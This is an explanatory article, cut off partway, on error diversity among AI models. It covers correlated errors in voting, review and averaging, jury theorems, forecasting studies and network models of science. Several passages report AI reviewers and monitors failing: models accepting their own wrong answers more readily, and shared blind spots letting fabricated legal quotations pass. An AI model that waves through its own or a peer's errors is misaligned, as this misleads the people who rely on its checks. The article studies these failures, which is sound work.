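# Error diversity among independently trained AI models

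## What error diversity is and what it is for

Error diversity is the degree to which AI models fail on different questions, or give different wrong answers to the same question. It matters wherever people rely on several models to catch one another's mistakes, as they now do when grading test answers, reviewing code and monitoring deployed systems. Models that make the same mistakes can agree on a wrong answer with full confidence, and their agreement does not reveal the error.

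A small example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The assistants answered separately. If one of them had to grade another's answer without an answer key, it would probably work the problem out for itself, arrive at "walk", and mark the answer correct.

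Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tried this arrangement on large sets of multiple-choice questions. They used each provider's most accurate model as a judge and scored the other models against its answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of more accurate ones because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

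A California lawyer relied on this kind of check in an appeal decided in September 2025. He drafted his briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and then ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The opinion, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, appears in the American Public Transportation Association's compilation *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025). The court did not report what the other platforms answered. They may have missed the fabricated quotations, or they may have flagged some that the lawyer did not remove, as he admitted filing the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

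Models that check one another are often related. A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch and that other models derive from. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and alter. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so the student can pick up the teacher's tendencies without a copy of its weights. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model ecosystem consists of all the models in use, together with the weights, data, tests and outputs that pass between their makers.

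### Three ways to correct an error

In collective correction, other models remove one model's mistakes. They can do this through voting, review, or competition between lines of work.

In a vote, several models answer the same question and a rule picks the most common answer, or averages the answers if they are numbers. The vote removes a mistake when more models avoid it than make it. A vote can also be right when most of the models are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. If three models out of seven are right and the other four each choose a different wrong option, the right answer wins. This is why the definition of error diversity covers giving different wrong answers as well as failing on different questions. A joint failure, where two models both miss a question, harms a vote less than a shared wrong answer, where they both choose the same wrong option.

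In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the gap in scores could come from weak models outvoting a strong one, which can happen even when errors are independent, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is about the rate expected if each had guessed at random among four options.

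In review, one model accepts or rejects another's work. There is no majority vote, so an error goes through unless the reviewer objects. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%. Neither model's accuracy changes, but the second case has ten times as many undetected errors. Gorbett and colleagues add that people who build such checks almost never test whether the two models make different errors.

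The problem is clearest when a model reviews its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each judged wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images. They did this in fresh sessions, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each error was across models. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

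Rival lines of work correct errors more slowly. Models, or teams of models working as agents, pursue competing hypotheses or methods, and the accumulating results show which is better. Nobody needs to spot the mistake in a given answer, because the worse approach falls behind as long as it has a rival. Suppose 20 research agents can choose between two methods, and the better method does badly in its first experiment through bad luck. If the agents share every result at once and each switches to whichever method looks better, all 20 may abandon the better method within days. This is called lock-in, because no one is then gathering the evidence that would restore the better method. Transient diversity prevents lock-in. It is a spread of beliefs or methods that lasts long enough for testing and then gives way to agreement.

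Voting and review need models whose errors differ when they answer, while competition between lines of work needs different ideas to survive until someone has tested them. A population of models can have either kind of diversity without the other. Twenty copies of one model, each told to stick with a different method, would keep all the methods in use, but they would be useless as voters on any question the model gets wrong, and they would interpret the final evidence with the same blind spots. Models with very different blind spots, meanwhile, may all switch to the same promising method once they see each other's results.

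### What error diversity is easily mistaken for

Counting models can overstate how many independent judgments they provide, because two models may make nearly the same errors. One public leaderboard hosted over 2,000 models when Kim and colleagues wrote. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, they found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. This is unsurprising, since one seems to be the other with vision added. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, says that adding agents to a system cannot catch a flaw that every agent has. When such a flaw leads the agents to the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like successful corroboration from the outside.

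Using models from different vendors does not guarantee that their errors will differ. The most striking pair that Kim and colleagues found on HELM was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. That pair is extreme, but milder overlap is common across vendors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between their errors fell, but false agreement barely changed.

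The same difficulty turns up in a review experiment. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had models look for them. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4, from another developer, raised the share to 56.7%. The gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from the difference between the models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. Song also separates the use of a different model from other kinds of independence, such as a reviewer that has not seen the conversation behind the work, or one with no memory of an earlier review. These may be useful, but they don't change the model's weights or training.

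Varied wording is more deceptive, because it looks like varied thinking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints Gemini's and DeepSeek's answers to the car-wash question. One argues that walking is efficient, while the other first says the question is trickier than it sounds, but both wrongly recommend walking. Rewording the question also made little difference. Li and colleagues gave it to seven open-weight models in six phrasings, and six of the models preferred walking every time. Error diversity concerns only whether models make mistakes on different questions, so a set of models can have very little of it even when their answers are worded very differently.

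Random noise does make errors differ. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one model asked the same question 50 times may give several answers. Voting over the 50 answers removes much of that variation, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer-science course, each using their own prompts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, whenever at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, resampling and rewording would not have corrected the answer, because GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who had tried that question, though on average only two or three people had.

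Noise can also inflate measured error diversity. If a developer turns up the randomness, the models will disagree more and their errors will be less correlated, but each model will probably be wrong more often. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that a more diverse checker may have a higher error rate that cancels the benefit of its lower correlation.

### How independent is "independently trained"?

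Independence in training is a matter of degree. Two models trained separately by different companies can still have much in common. The table lists some typical relationships, from closest to most distant.

| Pair of models | What differs | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of one base model | The data in the last stage of training | The base weights, and whatever errors came with them |
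| A teacher and its student | The weights, and often the size and design | The teacher's answers, including the wrong ones |
| Two base models from one company | The training run, and often the size | Training text, methods, staff, internal tests |
| Two base models from different companies | The training run, the staff, the private data | Public web text, published methods, text from other models, a common teacher, the benchmarks and AI judges that guide development |

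Even the models in the last row are not fully independent. Both companies may have trained on the same web pages, leading their models to repeat the same popular misconception, and then kept whichever version scored best on the same public test.

However, models that share a component do not necessarily share errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or models will tend to fail the same people. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, meaning a large model that others adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Much depended on the method of adaptation, and training only a simple classifier on top of the shared model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning did. The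 models were small by current standards, so the size of the effects may not carry over. Still, a shared component is a good reason to measure how often models make the same errors, though it does not show how often they do. Models can also share errors when no public information about their origins links them, as the Google and Writer models show.

### Where the question comes from

The concern with shared algorithms took its present form in research on hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire in turn from one pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, so its choice is subject to the same mistakes instead of resting on a fresh judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan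 proved that, under fairly mild conditions and for some levels of accuracy, each firm does best to adopt the algorithm, but together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own rankings. Bommasani and colleagues then extended the idea of monoculture from identical systems to similar ones, and focused on applicants whom every system rejects. A follow-up study of commercial systems, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), found that they all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than would be expected from their separate error rates. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes anyone more likely to be rejected everywhere.

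In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better when some of its members work on the theory that currently looks worse. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later simulated scientists who learn from each other's results. He found that a group sometimes reaches the truth more often when each member sees the results of fewer colleagues, a finding now called the Zollman effect. Kitcher and Zollman worried that communities would abandon rival ideas too early, while the writers on monoculture worried about decision-makers who have the same faults from the start. Both worries apply to AI models that learned from much the same text and now read one another's output.

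## How much independence collective correction needs

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same better than one-half chance of being right and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no clue about whether the others are. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

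If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right on 32.77% of questions, exactly four on 40.96% and exactly three on 20.48%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

Models that trained on the same web pages tend to make the same errors even when they answer separately, so answering separately is not enough to make them independent in this sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann call it a tempting mistake to infer independence from separate voting. Jurors who heard the same lying witness will tend to make the same error even if a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another's votes.

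### What shared errors do to a vote

The simplest way to add shared error to the example is to suppose that on a fraction c of questions, all five models are right or wrong together, with an 80% chance of being right. On the remaining questions they answer independently. Each model is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. The majority is now right 87.1% of the time at c = 0.5 and 82.8% at c = 0.8. Extra models help little, because they don't improve accuracy on the questions where all models are right or wrong together. Even an unlimited number of models would reach only 90% at c = 0.5 and 84% at c = 0.8.

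Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes a 1989 model in which even partial copying can limit a majority vote's accuracy. Each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. If that probability is at least 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's accuracy, adding voters no longer brings the majority's accuracy close to 100%. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%. Suppose the leader is a teacher model with 80% accuracy, and each of its students copies its answer on a random 40% of questions and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. When the teacher is wrong, a student is right only if it does not copy and then answers correctly, which happens 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). In a very large group, most students are then wrong, so the majority is right only when the teacher is, 80% of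 the time, even though the correlation between two students' errors is just 0.16.

A higher correlation can do less harm. Suppose every model gets half of all questions right because they are easy, and on the other half each model is independently right 60% of the time. Average accuracy is again 80%, and the correlation is 0.25. A vote of five is right 84.1% of the time, worse than the 90.7% under the shared draw at c = 0.25. With an unlimited number of models, though, the vote is right 100% of the time, compared with 95% under the shared draw. Kaniovski showed in 2010 that voters' accuracy and pairwise correlation alone do not determine how often their majority is right, according to Braha and de Aguiar (2026) in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*.

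The limit on what voting can correct depends on how often a shared cause makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with very many voters, the majority's error rate equals the share of cases in which this happens. Suppose a fifth of all questions are traps like the car-wash question, on which each model is right only 20% of the time, and on the rest each is right 95% of the time. Each model's overall accuracy is then 80%. A vote of five raises accuracy to 81.1%, but an unlimited vote brings it back to 80%, because the majority gets every trap wrong and every other question right.

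### The effective number of models

When models give numbers, such as probabilities, people usually average them instead of taking a vote. The cost of shared error is then easy to calculate. Suppose the errors of n models all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and every pair of models has error correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

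variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors of m models were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the effective number of models, meaning the number of fully independent models that would give the same gain from averaging. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and the limit is 2. At 0.8, five models are equivalent to 1.19, and the limit is 1.25. Even at 0.1, a thousand models are equivalent to only about ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about information sources in general, finding that the upper bounds on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low".

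The effective number leaves out any bias that all the models share, such as a tendency to overestimate how likely events are, and averaging does not remove that bias. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) lists it as a separate term in the error of an average, along with the unpredictability of the outcome itself. The effective number is also only a rough guide to the accuracy of majority votes. It is 2.5 in both examples with a correlation of 0.25, although the majorities differ in accuracy.

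*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The judges' vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently, the vote was right on about 94%. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, but a third of the items were among those people disagreed about most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that a narrow human majority rejected.

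### Spiro's forecasting study

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly three models' errors correlate when they forecast real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model got the same prompt, which gave the question and its background and told the model to reply with only a number. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The error correlation was 0.822 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.748 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.742 between Claude and Gemini.

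The mean correlation between the models' errors is 0.771, so the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models. All three also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove errors that all go in the same direction.

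Some of the correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event increases all of their errors at once. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and their forecasts scatter independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is still 0.96. The figure of 1.2 is therefore a fair estimate of how much averaging helped on these questions, but a poor measure of how similar the models are. Spiro also compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a 2014 publication, which used different questions.

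*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same effect in daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time, so the models were nearly always wrong together when the stock fell.

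Spiro's study has other limits. The models made their forecasts in 2025 about events from as early as 2019, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and without those questions the mean correlation was 0.781. Much stronger systems have also since replaced the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024.

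Newer evidence supports this, though with a different measure. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six Claude and Qwen models on prediction-market events. The correlation between their squared errors averaged 0.42 for events before the training cutoff and 0.62 for later ones. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so these correlations should not be used in the formula for the effective number. They do suggest that models make more similar errors on events they cannot have read about, perhaps because they all fall back on how often such events usually happen.

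Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After accounting for people's movement towards the true outcome, human forecasts did not shift detectably towards the models'. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Before ChatGPT's release, people already overestimated the likelihood of much the same kinds of events as the models later did. This suggests that the models learned the errors from human writing, though the comparison covers only five categories of question.

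### When disagreement helps

For averages, an exact identity shows how much the members' disagreement is worth:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the spread, which is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and that mean. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity, the ambiguity decomposition, in the mid-1990s. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each member's error is the error of the mean forecast plus the member's distance from that mean. Squaring this sum produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross terms cancel when averaged over the members because distances from a mean add up to zero.

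Diversity is most useful when it doesn't make the individual models less accurate. Suppose two events both happen. Model A gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, while model B gave them 0.5 and 0.9. Each model has an average squared error of 0.13. Their average forecast is 0.7 for both events, with a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the spread (the variance of the two models' forecasts for each event). If B had made the same forecasts as A, it would have been just as accurate, but averaging would not have reduced the error.

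A bad model also adds spread. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to an event that happens. The squared error of their average is 0.09. Adding a fourth model that gives a probability of 0.1 increases the spread from 0.0267 to 0.0875, but it also raises the members' average squared error from 0.1167 to 0.29. As a result, the squared error of the average more than doubles, to 0.2025. Extra spread helps only when it outweighs the rise in the members' average error, as *LoMETab* (2026) points out.

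*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts on 113 questions from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting. All five models were about equally accurate, so adding one whose forecasts differed from the others' sacrificed little individual accuracy. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but leaving it out hurt the best combination most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers treat the ranking as more reliable than the effect sizes.

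Weaker models can be worth combining too. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. That result is less impressive given that each group had about 70 pairs. Adding more models did not consistently help.

The identity does not hold for voting. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that a group's classification error can exceed its members' average error. Suppose three models are all right on 40% of yes/no questions, and exactly one is right on each of the remaining 60%. If each is the only correct model equally often, every model is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40%.

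### Voting compared with checking

With a reliable checker, only one model needs to be right. In the five-model example, at least one model is right 99.97% of the time if their errors are independent, but 90.0% of the time at c = 0.5.

| Error correlation, c | Effective number of models (for averaging) | Majority is right | At least one model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 94.2% | 99.97% |
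| 0.5 | 1.67 | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Independence still matters when there is a checker. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 roughly doubles the vote's error rate, from 5.8% to 12.9%. The chance that all five models fail, leaving the checker no correct answer to accept, rises about 300-fold, from 0.03% to 10%.

Voting works better when models give different wrong answers, but a perfect checker rejects all wrong answers whether they match or not, so the group fails only when every model is wrong. A checker also makes weak models more useful. Suppose two models that are right 30% of the time join three that are right 80% of the time, all with independent errors. The majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 71.6%, but the chance that at least one model is right rises from 99.2% to 99.6%.

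Checking has a further advantage when a task has many valid answers, such as writing a program or a proof. Suppose 70% of attempts are valid but split evenly among seven answers, while the other 30% all give the same wrong answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that in such cases a valid answer becomes less likely to win as the number of votes grows. A perfect checker would find a valid answer among five independent attempts 99.8% of the time.

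Computer-verified proofs come close to this ideal. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The next day the Lean community announced full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). No second model had to agree with Claude, though people still had to make sure that the statement Lean checked was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

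Most checkers make mistakes, and these matter more as the number of attempts grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a fallible checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but that adding more attempts eventually stops helping. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance of success after five attempts is 4.4%, compared with 4.9% for a perfect checker. After 500 attempts it is 17%, compared with 99.3%. Asking the same checker again may not help, because its repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. Error diversity therefore also matters when the checker is an AI model.

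Some judgments can't be checked before someone has to act on them, such as a forecast about next year or a judgment that a research plan will prove worthwhile. People can then see only how far the models agree, and how much that agreement is worth depends on how independent the models' errors are. In the five-model example, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time if errors are independent, but only 84.9% of the time at c = 0.5. Disagreement can mislead people too. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

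Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label, so a user would have seen no sign of the error. On 22 more items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so a user would have had a reason to check.

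## What models of science say about communication

The formulas for votes and averages start from a fixed set of answers. Agents pursuing rival lines of work correct errors differently, because they keep gathering evidence and what they hear from one another affects what they test next. Philosophers of science have studied this with computer simulations, many of them based on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Kevin Zollman applied that model to scientists in 2007.

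### The Bala–Goyal model

Each agent in a group chooses repeatedly between two actions, such as prescribing an established drug or a new one. The agents know that the established drug works half the time, but they don't know whether the new drug's success rate is 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is small. In the simulations it is 0.5 + ε, so the new drug is better. An agent's belief is the probability it gives to the new drug being better, and the agents start with random beliefs between 0 and 1.

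In every round, agents whose belief is above 0.5 try the new drug n times, and the others use the old one. Each agent then sees its own results and those of its neighbours, meaning the agents that the network links it to, and adjusts its belief by Bayes' rule. If a batch of n trials has k successes, its probability is proportional to (0.5 + ε)^k × (0.5 − ε)^(n − k) if the new drug is better, and to (0.5 − ε)^k × (0.5 + ε)^(n − k) if it is worse. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the odds change, where the odds are the belief divided by one minus the belief:

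new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(2k − n)

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. An agent who sees several batches adds up their exponents.

Results from the old drug never change a belief, because its success rate is 0.5 in either case. Once every belief is below 0.5, the group therefore stays with the old drug permanently. Zollman points out in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that passive observers would not get stuck this way, because evidence about an abandoned treatment could still reach them.

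### How a group loses the better option

If ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the new drug works 50.1% of the time, and each success beyond the number of failures multiplies the odds by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. Four agents start out slightly in favour of the new drug, so all four test it.

| Agent | Starting belief | Successes in 1,000 trials | Belief if everyone sees everything | Belief in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
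| 1 | 0.52 | 495 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 460 | 0.431 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 495 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 495 | 0.491 | 0.571 |

The average batch has 501 successes. Three of the agents fall just short of that, while agent 2 gets a result so low that it occurs only about once in 200 batches. If all four agents see all the results, each counts 1,945 successes and 2,055 failures. The exponent is −110, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.644. Agent 4's odds drop from 1.5 to 0.966, a belief of 0.491. All four switch to the old drug and testing stops, even though one more batch would have about a 40% chance of producing the 505 or more successes needed to bring agent 4's belief back above 0.5.

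In the ring, agent 4 is linked only to agents 1 and 3, so it never sees agent 2's bad batch. It counts 1,485 successes and 1,515 failures, so its odds fall only to 1.33 and it keeps testing.

Agent 4 may still fail to bring the group back to the new drug. Agent 3, who can see Agent 4's results, will return to the drug once they include 50 more successes than failures. Agent 4 will give up on the drug if they include 72 more failures than successes. A little under two-thirds of the time, Agent 3 returns before Agent 4 gives up.

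In Zollman's example, two of four researchers begin by testing the better treatment. If each of the two has a 40% chance of a mildly discouraging result, there is a 16% chance that both get one and the group drops the treatment after a single round. The more confident of the two would have kept testing it if she had not seen the other's result.

### Zollman's simulations

Bala and Goyal had proved something similar for infinitely many agents. If the agents stand in a line and see only their immediate neighbors, they are certain to settle on the better action. If everyone can also see a small "royal family", the whole population has some chance of settling on the worse one, because unlucky results in the family can mislead everyone at once.

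Zollman asked whether this also happened in small groups, and whether the cause was the family's special position or the greater number of links. He simulated three networks, with 10,000 runs for each group size. In the ring, each agent sees two others. The wheel is a ring in which one agent is also linked to everyone, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone. The ring settled on the better action most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network has no privileged member, so the problem was the number of links. When groups succeeded, the complete network was fastest and the ring slowest.

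He then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, the share of possible links that were present predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure. In four of the five most reliable ones, removing any link would have split the group. The success rates of six-agent networks ranged from a little over 80% to nearly 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand, so a slightly more reliable network could take much longer to succeed.

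Sparse networks are more reliable because unlucky results influence only nearby agents. After a disappointing round, about four times as many agents changed their action in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. Good results also spread slowly in sparse networks, which is why the ring takes so long.

A sparse network still needs to connect every agent. In the simulations of *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), random networks did badly because they were often split into separate parts. If every agent in one part has given up on the better action, they never learn of the others' successes with it. Connected groups settled on the wrong answer in only a few runs, all with complete networks and harder problems.

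In 2010 Zollman extended the model and found that giving the agents stubborn beliefs also prevents lock-in. An agent that begins with a strong opinion needs a lot of contrary evidence before it changes its action, so one round of bad results cannot change the whole group's behavior. With very stubborn agents, the complete network did best, since it gave them enough evidence to change their minds eventually. When stubborn agents were combined with a sparse network, many groups had still not agreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, attribute this failure to the cut-off, because all the networks reach the right answer if the simulation runs for long enough. The difference between agreeing late and never agreeing may not matter much to a group with a deadline.

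Zollman concluded that a group needs transient diversity, which can come from sparse links between scientists or from beliefs that are slow to change. Kitcher had proposed rewarding scientists with credit for working on theories they believed to be wrong. In Zollman's model, every scientist instead pursues the theory that looks best to them, and they disagree because they have seen different results or started with different opinions.

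### The ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example was peptic ulcer disease. Bacteria and excess stomach acid were both early candidates for its cause. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method could not detect the spiral bacteria involved in ulcers. Research concentrated on acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers. Zollman argued that Palmer's study had been too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read or believed the study.

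Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been much bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a word that includes it. Researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published. By then, others had failed to replicate early experiments, which had used the wrong microbes, surgeons were having success with an operation that reduced stomach acid, and many doctors blamed stress.

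The search covered one database and one language, and software had tagged many of the papers without human review, so the search may have missed some bacterial research. Even so, the case best known as a historical example of the Zollman effect probably isn't one. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find, because a misleading result usually divides a field instead of persuading everyone in it.

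They also point out that when more people see a flawed study, more people can spot the flaw, which the Bala–Goyal model leaves out. Two researchers had already warned about the staining method Palmer used, and he cited their paper. The model's agents cannot object to a method because they only count successes and failures.

### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. It compares the ring with the complete network, using at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The ring's advantage depended on three conditions.

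The difference in success rates appears only when the two actions are almost equally good. With ten agents and 1,000 trials each, it was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5% because large samples rarely mislead anyone about a gap of that size. If half of the ten agents start by testing the new drug, they run 5,000 trials together in the first round. Failures outnumber successes in 44% of such rounds when the drug works 50.1% of the time, but in only about one in 5,000 when it works 52.5% of the time.

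The ring's advantage over the complete network grows when batches are small, because agents then update on short runs of results, which are more often misleading. It shrinks in large groups, which gather more data in each round. With 100 agents and a drug that works 50.1% of the time, agents in the complete network found the better action in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the ring. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977.

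Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the ring in this model, but for most settings it was just as reliable and much faster. They also find it odd to share less data just when data are scarce. A group can instead share all its data and avoid dropping an option too soon by requiring more evidence first, or by having some members keep exploring both options.

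They tested the second idea by rerunning a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the action that looks worse. When agents explored 5% of the time, the ring did better. When they explored 35% of the time, the complete network did better, because exploration kept the agents testing both options even when they saw each other's results. Here too, the differences shrank as the problem became easier.

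Other changes to the model can remove the effect. Frey and Šešelja report that it does not appear in a simulation where scientists exchange arguments, and that more realistic assumptions can eliminate it even in some cases of difficult research. They regard such models as a way to generate hypotheses that then need historical or experimental support. Rosenstock and colleagues are less critical, but they agree that nobody knows how many real communities resemble the settings in which the effect occurs.

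### Searching among many solutions

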